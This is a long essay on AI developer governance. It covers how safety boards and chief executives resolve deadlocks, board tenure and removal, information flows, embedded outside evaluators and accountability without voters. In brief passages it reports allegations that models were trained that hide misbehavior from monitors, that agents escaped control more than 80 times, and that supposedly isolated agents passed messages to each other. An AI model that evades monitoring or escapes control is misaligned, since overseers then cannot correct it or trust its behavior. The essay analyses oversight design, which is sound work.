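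A casting vote breaks a tie. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, describes *Kleinberg v. Aharon*, a case in which a board of six had deadlocked and the company was close to collapse. A judge agreed to appoint an outsider called a custodian. The firm says a custodian can act as an extra director to resolve such a deadlock.

Companies can avoid needing a judge to break a tied board vote by giving the chair a casting vote in advance. This settles ties quickly, but it lets the chair's side win with only half the votes. If the chief executive is also the chair, the chief executive decides every tied vote on safety.

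When a vote in Britain's House of Commons is tied, the Speaker by convention votes for further debate where possible, and otherwise against making a change that has no majority. A developer could likewise require its chair to break ties in favor of more testing. The chair would then have no real choice, and in effect no model could be released without a majority.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

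Before the company builds a model, the board and chief executive could agree on what would trigger extra testing. This is often easier than deciding case by case, since nobody yet knows which launch the rule will delay.

The trigger for more testing has to be something both sides can observe. An agreement to test whenever the risk exceeds 2.5% would not help in the example, because the board would still estimate the risk at 5% and the chief executive at 1%. A better rule might require ten more days of tests if a model breaks into at least three of ten practice networks. Anyone can count the networks, although choosing three as the threshold still takes judgment.

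SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but lets them choose the numbers. Law professor Stavros Gadinis, writing in Fortune, wants companies to hold senior officers accountable when a model crosses a threshold. Gadinis also thinks courts could review how a company makes safety decisions, much as they already examine whether a board took its job seriously when it sold the company. Judges would assess whether the directors had used a sound process to estimate the risk, without having to decide whether it was 1% or 5%.

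SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold could go out of date, because better training methods may produce an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. California's Department of Technology must review this and other definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to lawmakers. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

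Managers can also keep a model just below a threshold by choosing easier tests, stopping after two successful break-ins or giving the model too little time. Models may also distort the results. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI has trained models that try to hide misbehavior from monitors. And a threshold achieves little unless the developer has already decided what it must do when a model crosses it. OpenAI's written policy did not specify this for its "Critical" level of cyber capability.

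### Letting an outsider decide

An outsider can settle a dispute even when the board is united and neither it nor the chief executive will back down. The main difficulty is finding someone who understands the subject, is independent of both sides and can rule while the decision still matters.

#### Arbitrators and experts

An arbitrator is a private judge whose ruling the parties have agreed to accept. Arbitrators are well suited to contract questions, such as whether a charter gives the board a veto. But a ruling can settle one decision without ending the conflict behind it. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever used an arbitrator in 2024 and were back in court the same year.

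In expert determination, a specialist answers a narrow technical question. Buyers and sellers of companies often use an independent accountant to settle the final price this way. The method fits the example well because the two sides disagree only about the size of a risk. An expert who estimated the risk at 3% would order the tests, for a net benefit of 2 units, while one who estimated it at 2% would let the release go ahead.

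The expert should make an independent estimate rather than average the two sides' figures, because averaging gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. In this case the average of 5% and 1% is also 3%, so both methods give the same answer. But a chief executive who knew that the expert would average could claim a risk of zero, which would bring the result down to the break-even point, and the board could respond by claiming 10%.

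Baseball's salary arbitrators choose one side's figure instead of averaging the two. This discourages extreme claims, but it can produce the wrong decision in a safety dispute. If the expert believed the figure was 3%, a chief executive who offered 2% would beat a board that stuck to 5%, because 2% is closer to 3%. The developer would then skip tests that the expert thought worthwhile.

Independence may be the hardest condition to meet, because AI developers hire so many of the people who understand their models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former Anthropic trustee, among its writers and Dean Ball among its advisers. By the time it appeared in November, Cuéllar worked for Anthropic and Ball for OpenAI. Such moves would give a board or a rival reason to question an expert's ruling, though they do not show that either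 Cuéllar or Ball had been biased.

How quickly an outsider can settle a dispute depends on whether they are ready before it starts. Darmon and Reed attribute the slowness of Meta's Oversight Board, which issued fewer than 250 decisions in five years, partly to its use of prominent part-time members. They contrast it with User Rights, a private body that reviews thousands of online content disputes a year. A safety expert would need to know the developer's systems in advance, because one who started learning them on the first day of a ten-day dispute would probably finish too late.

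The default still matters while the expert deliberates. If the developer can release the model in the meantime, a ruling for the board may come too late to prevent harm. If the developer must wait, the chief executive's release is delayed for as long as the expert takes, even if the expert finally rejects the board's case.

#### Court-appointed custodians

Section 226 of Delaware's corporation law lets any stockholder ask the state's Court of Chancery, which handles business disputes, to appoint a custodian for a deadlocked company. Justia's *Appointment of custodian or receiver of corporation on deadlock* (2021) lists two grounds. The first is that the stockholders are too divided to elect new directors. The second is that the directors are so divided that the business is suffering or faces irreparable injury, and the stockholders cannot end the division.

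A custodian would ordinarily keep the business running rather than liquidate it. But the law firm Cole Schotz explains that judges have wide discretion and may authorize a sale.

The leading example is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Shawe v. Elting* (2017). Philip Shawe and Elizabeth Elting founded TransPerfect, a successful translation company, and ran it together as co-chief executives. Elting owned half the stock, while Shawe owned 49% and controlled his mother's 1%. The bylaws provided for three directors unless the stockholders fixed a different number, but Shawe and Elting had been the only two since 2007, with no third director to break ties.

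The two founders blocked each other's plans for hiring, pay and acquisitions, which the trial judge called "mutual hostaging." Acquisitions had generally accounted for at least 16.5% of annual revenue, but the company made none after 2013. Staff complained that the founders gave them opposite orders. The company stayed profitable throughout, so no one could have judged from profits alone how badly its leadership had broken down.

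Elting asked for a custodian in May 2014. That December the court declined to appoint a temporary one before trial, according to *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company* (2014). After a six-day trial, the judge appointed a custodian to mediate, but the talks failed. In August 2015, he declined to leave the founders to fight. He also refused to install a custodian as a third director, because both founders were fairly young and the court might have had to supervise them for decades. He ordered a sale of the company as a last resort.

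The Delaware Supreme Court upheld that decision in February 2017. The custodian looked for buyers from March to November, according to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2018). Meanwhile, Shawe pursued what the Delaware Court of Chancery called "an aggressive campaign of collateral litigation," whose targets included Elting and the custodian. In 2018 the courts approved a $770 million sale to Shawe, according to an article on TransPerfect's website.

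The forced sale took about four years to end the deadlock, and it gave Shawe the whole company even though the judge had found that he secretly read Elting's emails and that her distrust of him was justified. A forced sale of an AI developer could similarly hand it to a buyer who cared little about its mission.

Section 226 probably would not help with a typical safety dispute, because a united safety board that vetoes a united management team is not a divided board of directors. If the directors did split, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust are stockholders that could probably end the split on their company's board by replacing directors. The law also concerns injury to the business, and a judge might not see a profitable but dangerous model as an injury until something went wrong.

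FindLaw's *Appointment of custodian or receiver of corporation on deadlock* requires anyone who requests a custodian for a charity like the OpenAI Foundation to send Delaware's attorney general a copy of the request within a week. The attorney general would therefore at least learn of a request involving the Foundation's own board.

#### California's SB 53

SB 53 lets a developer choose its own safety rules and then requires it to follow them. A company that trains frontier models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Trust but Verify*, the state trusts companies to design safeguards because they have most of the technical knowledge, and it gives officials the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which argues that AI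 changes too fast for detailed rules.

State law could strengthen a safety board. If a developer's framework required the board's approval before each release, a chief executive who went ahead without it would be breaking the law as well as company rules.

But the developer can rewrite its framework without anyone else's consent, and has 30 days to publish and explain a major change. A chief executive who controlled the framework could apparently drop the requirement for ten days of tests, release the model the next day and give the reasons weeks later. A safety board would therefore need a veto over changes to the framework. Legal penalties for breaking promises may also encourage developers to make vaguer ones.

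The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million. If a unit in the example is worth $1 million, the certainty of one maximum fine would raise the value of testing to the chief executive from 4 units to 5, still only half of what the tests cost.

Enforcement also depends on somebody noticing a violation. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

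On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the complaint cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose board's safety committee was supposed to prevent such failures.

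California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards.

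A court order would be the strongest remedy available because it would bind both the board and the chief executive, but it is slow to obtain. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. The attorney general opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The lawsuit came almost four months after the disclosure, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Even a state with legal powers can struggle to learn what happened inside a developer. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

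### Comparing the rules

The table compares the rules for a dispute like the one in the example, where a few days matter and the two sides disagree about a technical risk.

| Rule | Speed | Expertise | Openness to manipulation | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release without approval | Immediate hold, but no time limit | The board's | The board can demand more than it needs | Strong, unless the delay itself does harm |
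| Release unless vetoed | Fast | The board's, if managers inform it in time | Managers can report late or say little | Weak if the board is split or slow |
| Definition of a safety matter | Fast if clear | That of whoever drafted it | Either side can relabel a decision | Decides whether any safeguard applies |
| Suspensive veto | Fixed | The board's, plus any test results | Either side can wait out the clock | Good only if useful work fills the delay |
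| Supermajority override | Days | The full board's | Depends on appointments and attendance | Protects a veto if the bar is high |
| Casting vote | Immediate | The chair's | High if the chair belongs to one side | Depends on the chair |
| Advance threshold | Immediate once results arrive | That of whoever designed the tests | Managers can choose easy tests | Good until the threshold goes out of date |
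| Arbitration | Usually months | Mostly legal | Moderate | Better for disputes over authority than over risk |
| Expert determination | Days, if the expert is ready | High | Either side can exaggerate or withhold data | Good if the model waits |
| Custodian under section 226 | Months or years | Business and law | Either side can prolong the lawsuit | Poor, because the law looks at harm to the business |
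| SB 53 | Months | Mostly the developer's | The developer writes and amends its own framework | Modest, but applies even without a safety board |

Combining rules can make up for some of these weaknesses. Suppose an expert who already knows the developer's systems must decide within three days, the model is held until then, and testing starts immediately. If the expert sides with the board, the total delay is still ten days, because three days of testing are already done. If the expert sides with the chief executive, the developer loses 3 units instead of 10. The board can no longer use an indefinite hold to demand concessions, and the chief executive gains nothing by waiting.

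Letting an outside expert settle the dispute would require the chief executive to accept the expert's judgment on a launch worth a great deal of money, and the board to accept that the expert might approve a model it feared. No frontier developer is publicly known to have given an outside expert that power.

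## How should a safety board be appointed, removed and informed?

An outside expert can settle one dispute, but the board and the chief executive can disagree again over the next model. Tenure rules affect how long these disputes can continue, because they determine when each side leaves and who picks the replacements. A safety board also needs to know what the company's engineers know, or it will not notice when there is something to dispute.

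### How long should members serve?

Safety board members who cannot easily lose their seats are freer to object, but they can also hold out longer in a dispute. Most rules that make a safety board more independent therefore also prolong deadlocks.

Giving the board and the chief executive terms that begin and end on the same dates shortens stalemates. In the earlier calculation, a board that expected to outlast the chief executive was better off refusing a small improvement and waiting for the successor. If both sides must leave after a year, the board loses 6 points by refusing and only 4 by accepting, so it has no reason to wait. But a founder would have to accept a leaving date. Whoever makes the appointments could also replace both sides at once, and might choose a board that finds little to object to.

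The Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is the standard example of a board insulated by staggered terms. Its seven seats have 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years. A president can therefore count on filling only two seats in four years, and would not name a majority until the eighth year. But governors often resign early, which gives presidents more seats to fill.

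If a safety board had five members with five-year terms, one ending each year, a hostile appointer would have to wait more than two years for the three vacancies needed to appoint a majority. The company would have to wait just as long to replace an unreasonable board.

Anthropic's trustees elect one another every year, so their seats depend on their colleagues rather than on Dario Amodei. A trustee who irritates the others can lose the seat within a year, which might discourage the only member who thinks a model is dangerous from saying so.

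Members who can serve only a single long term have no reason to please whoever would decide on renewals. They may still hope for a job at the company afterward, and one of Anthropic's trustees took one in 2026. Banning members from such jobs for two years after leaving the board would help, but it would put off some candidates. Any term limit also needs to be in place before members take their seats. When Magnum gave Ben & Jerry's directors a nine-year limit, it counted years already served, which made the limit a way to remove sitting directors.

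### Removal and the Federal Reserve

A long term gives little protection if somebody can end it early. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court decided two cases about officials whom President Trump had tried to dismiss. Associated Press' *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports that presidents may now fire the heads of independent agencies other than the Federal Reserve at will, even where a statute requires a reason. That ruling, which concerned Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission, overturned a 1935 precedent.

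In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court of the United States voted five to four to keep the rule that a president needs "cause" to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve. President Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor, over alleged false statements on mortgage applications, which she denies making. The Court held that the rule sets a "substantial threshold". Whether an accusation meets it depends partly on how serious the conduct was and how closely it relates to the job. The governor must also receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them.

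The Federal Reserve is so far the only exception to the general rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Court has not decided whether Trump may remove Governor Lisa Cook. Trump has since set up a committee to consider removing her, with a closed hearing planned for December 14, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Cook calls the process unfair and has refused to attend the hearing, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

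Neither ruling binds a private company, but Cook's case shows that a charter allowing removal only for cause would need to define cause, name someone neutral to judge it, and say whether the member keeps the seat while the dispute is decided. The Court allowed judges to keep Cook in office during her lawsuit. It also warned that if any past misstep could justify removal, a governor would have that in mind when voting.

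An AI developer might define cause for removal as serious misconduct connected with a member's duties. Being wrong about a model should not qualify, since members who can lose their seats over one false alarm will raise few concerns. The company may then be stuck with members who are honest but bad at the job. Delaware normally lets stockholders remove directors without cause unless the board is staggered. A company that wanted to protect its directors this way would therefore generally need staggered terms, though trustees above the company do not face that problem.

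| Rule | Effect on the board's independence | Effect on deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Matching terms | Weak if one group makes all the appointments | Ends it when the terms end |
| Staggered terms | Strong, because nobody can replace a majority quickly | Can prolong it for years |
| A single limited term | Strong, unless members want jobs at the company | Brings in new members on a known date |
| Removal only for cause | Strong if someone neutral judges the cause | Prolongs it, because disagreement is not a cause |
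| Removal at will | None toward whoever holds the power | Ends it at once, in that party's favor |

A charter could protect the safety board's members from removal while letting them dismiss the chief executive at will. This would formally settle every deadlock in the board's favor, but staff and investors could still pressure the board into reversing a dismissal, as they did at OpenAI.

### Dismissing a leader by naming the next one

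Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, can vote a chancellor out only if a majority of all its members elects a successor in the same vote. Germans call this a constructive vote of no confidence. The politicians who drafted the 1949 constitution remembered that in the Weimar Republic, Communists and Nazis could combine against a government although they would never have formed one together. The Bundestag has voted on such a motion twice. Rainer Barzel fell two votes short of replacing Willy Brandt in 1972, and Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt in 1982.

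Suppose three of a developer's seven directors want to replace the chief executive with the head of research, two want an outsider, and two want no change. Five want the chief executive to go, but no successor has four votes. Under an ordinary rule, those five can remove the chief executive and leave the company without a leader, while a constructive rule keeps the chief executive in place until four directors agree on a successor.

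OpenAI's directors voted to remove their chief executive in 2023 without first securing a permanent successor. If the charter had required one who had accepted the job in writing, they might have learned before the vote how little support they had.

A safety board that cannot dismiss the chief executive would first need that power, since a constructive vote only limits how a body uses it. The search for a successor could also leak. Few people can run a frontier developer, and a chief executive who feels threatened can push out the likeliest successors. Worst of all, a chief executive caught lying about a dangerous model would stay in charge while the directors looked for a replacement. The charter could let the directors suspend the chief executive for 30 days in an emergency, though employees might react to a suspension as OpenAI's did to a dismissal.

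### Sending both sides out together

Ecuador's 2008 constitution lets the president dissolve the National Assembly in certain crises, but this triggers early elections for both. The Assembly has a similar power, which requires a two-thirds vote. Ecuadorians call the device *muerte cruzada*, or "crossed death". It addresses Linz's complaint that fixed terms leave a president and a legislature stuck with each other.

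President Guillermo Lasso used it on May 17, 2023, a day after the Assembly opened an impeachment hearing against him on embezzlement charges that he denied. He then governed by decree, under the Constitutional Court's review, for about six months. Lasso did not run again, and Daniel Noboa won the presidency in October. The largest party in the old Assembly was also the largest in the new one, so Noboa lacked a majority and had to look for a coalition.

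In a company, the effect would depend on who chose the replacements. In the earlier example, the chief executive wants safeguards of 3, the board wants 7 and the policy is stuck at 5. Suppose either side can end both tenures, and an outside panel would then appoint replacements who would settle on 4. The chief executive prefers 4 to 5, and so can threaten to end both tenures. The board would end up with 4 even if it resisted, so it may as well accept 4 now. If the panel's appointees would settle on 6, the board can make the same threat and get 6.

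The threat works only if the side making it is willing to leave. Leaving is easier for a part-time trustee, who gives up little, than for a founder, who may give up a life's work. But a founder who expects the panel to reappoint them has much less to fear.

To adopt mutual dissolution, a developer would have to name the panel in its charter and specify what happens until replacements arrive. A freeze on releases, with an exception for urgent repairs, would stop a departing chief executive from governing alone, as Lasso did. The charter would also need to bar a chief executive from dissolving a board that had begun to investigate them. Even then, the developer would have no settled leadership for weeks or months, and rivals would try to recruit its researchers from the first day.

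### Two boards, one above the other

A large German stock corporation has a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that oversees it, and nobody may sit on both. The supervisory board appoints managers for up to five years at a time and can dismiss them early only for an important reason, such as a serious breach of duty or a vote of no confidence by the stockholders.

Certain transactions also need the supervisory board's consent. If it refuses, the managers can ask the stockholders to overrule it, which takes three-quarters of the votes cast. In companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, the workforce fills half of the supervisory board's seats. If two successive votes on the same question tie, the chair has an extra vote. The stockholders' representatives can choose the chair if the two halves disagree on who it should be, so they can usually prevail.

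This design avoids separate tenures, because managers depend on the body that supervises them for their posts. An AI developer could copy most of it in a charter that banned overlapping membership and listed the decisions that need consent, including major releases and cuts to testing. Under such a charter, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors would have to give up one of their two board seats.

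Some parts of the German system might not work well at AI developers. German employees live mainly on wages, while many employees of AI developers own very valuable stock, so their representatives might side with a chief executive who wanted an early release. A three-quarters stockholder vote to override the board would be easier to reach than the 85% reported for Anthropic's trust. A board that meets a few times a year also depends on what managers tell it. Wirecard, a German payments company, had a supervisory board when it collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion on its books turned out to be missing.

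#### A special kind of corporation for AI

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a note in the Brooklyn Law Review, Carter (2026) proposes adding a version of the German system to Delaware law. An "Artificial Intelligence Corporation" would have a management board and a separate technical oversight board, each with defined powers. Its AI systems would have to pass gates during development. Carter argues that voluntary structures such as Anthropic's trust cannot withstand commercial pressure, and that a statute could make safety commitments enforceable.

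The gates are the most attractive part. A gate partway through development would have given OpenAI's directors an occasion to examine the models behind the Hugging Face attack before anyone proposed a release. A statute would also be harder to drop than a voluntary promise like the one Anthropic gave up in 2026.

But companies choose which state to incorporate in. If Delaware made the new form compulsory for AI developers, they could leave for Texas or Nevada, and if it made the form optional, the least careful would not adopt it. A federal law would avoid this. Lawmakers would also face the familiar problems of separating safety decisions from business ones and keeping thresholds up to date.

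Much would depend on whether the technical board could appoint and dismiss the managers, as supervisors can in the German model. If it could block a system at a gate but lacked this power, the law would create the mutual veto that it should avoid.

### A veto without the facts

Suppose that 5 out of every 100 models are dangerous and a developer's tests catch 4 of them. If every warning reaches the safety board, it can stop those 4. If managers treat half the warnings as minor and withhold them, the board has the same legal power but can stop only 2, and it will approve the other 3 in good faith.

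Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found this weakness in OpenAI's written procedures. A Preparedness Team tested models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to refer cases to management and the board. The chief executive appointed the advisory group after consulting the board, its membership rotated every year, and nothing protected members from dismissal. If the team saw a danger and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore relied on people the chief executive controlled to tell it when to overrule management.

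A board can protect itself to some extent by treating missing information as bad news. If no model can be released without its approval, it can refuse to approve any model until it has the full results of a fixed list of tests. Managers with good results will hand them over, so a missing result suggests a bad one. This works only for tests the board knows about, and not for surprises such as the messages OpenAI's staff noticed between supposedly isolated agents.

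#### Caputo's independent safety teams

Caputo wants developers to treat their safety teams somewhat as the United States treated its independent agencies. The board would ratify appointments to the teams and protect their members from dismissal. The teams would report directly to the board, and a fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for them. Caputo took the idea for the fund from the Federal Reserve, which is financed by interest on securities instead of annual appropriations from Congress.

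Caputo concedes that such teams would slow the company down and divert resources from useful products. He also noted that American courts were already turning against independent agencies. They have since gone much further, and the Federal Trade Commission, one of his two main examples, lost its protection in June 2026. This makes the analogy less attractive but only slightly weakens the argument, because the Court was interpreting the president's constitutional powers, which a chief executive does not have. Caputo also pointed out that a government is supposed to serve the public throughout, whereas an AI company's profits can conflict with the public good.

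A more practical objection is that protection from dismissal would be hard to enforce. Cook could ask a judge to keep her in office, but courts rarely force a private employer to take back an employee. A dismissed safety researcher would probably get money, and the board would still lose its source of information. Colleagues could also stop inviting a protected team to meetings.

OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in an outside review of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi says the stated grounds concerned improper sharing of information with outside safety collaborators. The company may have had a good case, but under a rule like the Federal Reserve's, it would have had to present that case and hear the researchers' response before dismissing them. Under Caputo's plan, the researchers would also have been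 able to communicate directly with the board throughout.

Independent teams need not add to the risk of deadlock. If they could investigate and report but not block a release, they would help the board decide whether to use its veto without having one themselves.

#### Staff, auditors and whistleblowers

A safety board with its own analysts can question test results instead of relying on a summary. OpenAI's committee is not known to have its own analysts. They need computing power as well as salaries, because they cannot repeat a test on a large model without it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on long-term safety. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, said when he resigned the next year that it had sometimes struggled to get enough. Someone outside management therefore needs to be able to check whether the company has provided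 the analysts' full budget.

Internal auditors check whether a company follows its own procedures. The head of internal audit usually reports to a committee of directors, which also approves the head's appointment and dismissal. For a safety board, auditors could sample warnings from test logs and trace how far up the company each one went. They are less useful when the procedures themselves are weak.

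Whistleblowers can report problems that auditors don't think to check. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers. The company must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. A quarterly update could arrive too late to affect a release that is days away. Anthropic's trustees are neither officers nor directors, so the law does not entitle them to see the reports. A charter could fix both problems by requiring the company to send urgent reports to the safety board the same day.

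### Outsiders inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman each promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Their companies also signed a White House accord that committed them to outside assessment. If they keep the promise, the evaluators will be able to see a problem without waiting for a manager to describe it.

Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, privileged legal material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears that evaluators could leak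 the design because they may also work for other developers.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what the passage contained.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. The table gives the main terms at both companies.

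| Assessor and host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Some material off limits; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons part of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it can speak to |
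| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. That would discourage employees who want to report something managers are hiding.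 OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, but Apollo finds no log of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined but not what the engineer said. This right to explain the limits of its work at least shows readers that there is a gap, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats that right as an essential part of the deal. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

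*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Some delay is sensible, because describing an unrepaired security flaw helps attackers. But if the company can release the model during the delay, the public learns of the danger too late.

Short visits limit what even a well-placed assessor can find. An earlier team investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the team had to hand much of its analysis to AI agents, though the investigators considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but this point comes from the investigators' own report.

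Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can penalize the bank, whereas AI developers choose their own assessors and could decide not to invite them back. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers have given it access and free use of their models. Other assessors have closer commercial ties to developers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that is also one of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

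A safety board could make the assessors more independent by choosing them, paying them from its own budget and deciding when their work ends. It could also receive their reports without redactions, since redactions are usually meant to keep secrets from competitors and attackers, not from directors or trustees bound to confidentiality. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. A board that commissioned such a check before approving a release would not have to rely only on the chief executive's word that the company had done what it promised.

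## What changes when no public elects either side?

A safety board with secure seats, its own analysts and honest reports would still not answer to most of the people its decisions affect. Voters elect both the president and the legislature, so they can eventually intervene when the two block each other. An AI developer has no electorate, so other groups have to put pressure on the board and the chief executive, and each group can do only part of what voters do.

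### What elections do in a stalemate

In 1909 Britain's House of Lords, most of whose members had inherited their seats, rejected a budget that the elected House of Commons had passed. The Liberal government called an election, lost many seats but stayed in office with the help of smaller parties, and the Lords let the budget through. After a second election in December 1910, over the Lords' veto, the government threatened to have the king appoint hundreds of new members. In 1911 the Lords gave up their power to block bills permanently.

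Before the elections, each house could claim to know what the public wanted. Afterward, the government had at least a better claim to a mandate than the Lords did. Elections also limit how long a dispute can last, because presidents and legislators with fixed terms know when voters will next choose and can't plan to hold out forever. Politicians who block something popular may also lose their seats.

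The threat of losing an election can break a deadlock before anyone votes. In the earlier example, the chief executive wants safeguards of 3, the board wants 7 and the policy is stuck at 5. Suppose voters wanted 6 and were about to choose the next chief executive. They would probably prefer a candidate who also wanted 6, and that successor would accept anything up to 7. The present chief executive could keep the job, and avoid a policy of 7, by agreeing to 6 now. If voters also chose the board and wanted 4, the board would have the same reason to give way.

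Elections do not always break a stalemate. In the winter of 1995–96, a budget fight between President Bill Clinton and a Republican Congress closed parts of the American government for 26 days. In polls, more people blamed the Republicans than blamed Clinton. The following November, voters re-elected Clinton and kept Republican majorities in both houses.

But Clinton and the Republicans had to run for re-election, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei do not. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, but only the other trustees vote on whether they stay. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to benefit humanity, so both sides in a dispute can claim to be protecting the public, and no vote will show which side the public supports. Fried and Reiter call mission guardians "agents without principals" because they answer only to themselves, which is nearly as true of a founder who holds most of the shareholder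 votes.

### Accountability without voters

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) studied powerful organizations with no electorate of their own, such as the World Bank and multinational companies. By their definition, people are accountable when others have the right to hold them to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Judging also requires information, but a developer that published every test result would still not be accountable if nobody could sanction it for a bad one.

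Accountability in this sense works after the fact. Grant and Keohane distinguish it from checks and balances, which prevent an action by requiring someone else's consent. An American president's veto is a check, while impeachment is a form of accountability. OpenAI's safety committee can check the company by halting a release, and the OpenAI Foundation can hold the company's directors to account by replacing them. Neither power lets the public hold the Foundation to account. Giving a safety board a stronger veto may prevent harm without making anyone answerable to the people at risk.

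On one common view, people with power should answer to those who gave it to them, and on another, they should answer to those they affect. National elections largely satisfy both, because voters choose the government and then live under it. In an AI company, founders and investors confer the power, but a dangerous model could harm people who own no shares. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect stockholders to object to conduct that benefits a firm but harms outsiders.

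Giving a vote to everyone affected would be difficult even in principle. An AI catastrophe could affect anyone alive, and no institution could hold an election for the whole world. Grant and Keohane point out that if everyone affected had a say, anyone who buys gasoline could take part in meetings of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. They therefore look for narrower ways to constrain powerful organizations, including courts, funding, markets and reputation.

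### Who stands in for voters?

The table applies their test to the groups that can put pressure on an AI developer.

| Group | Whom it represents | What it can see | What it can punish, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholders | Owners, according to their votes | Financial reports and reports on the public benefit | Poor returns or a neglected mission, by replacing directors, selling or suing |
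| Employees | Themselves | Much of the technical work, but few board discussions | Decisions they dislike, by leaving or reporting them |
| Business partners | Their own owners | Whatever contracts and joint work reveal | Threats to their interests, by withholding money or computing power |
| Customers | Themselves | The finished product and news about the company | Bad products or conduct, by leaving |
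| Attorneys general | Residents of one state | Records they can obtain by subpoena | Violations of law, by suing for penalties and court orders |
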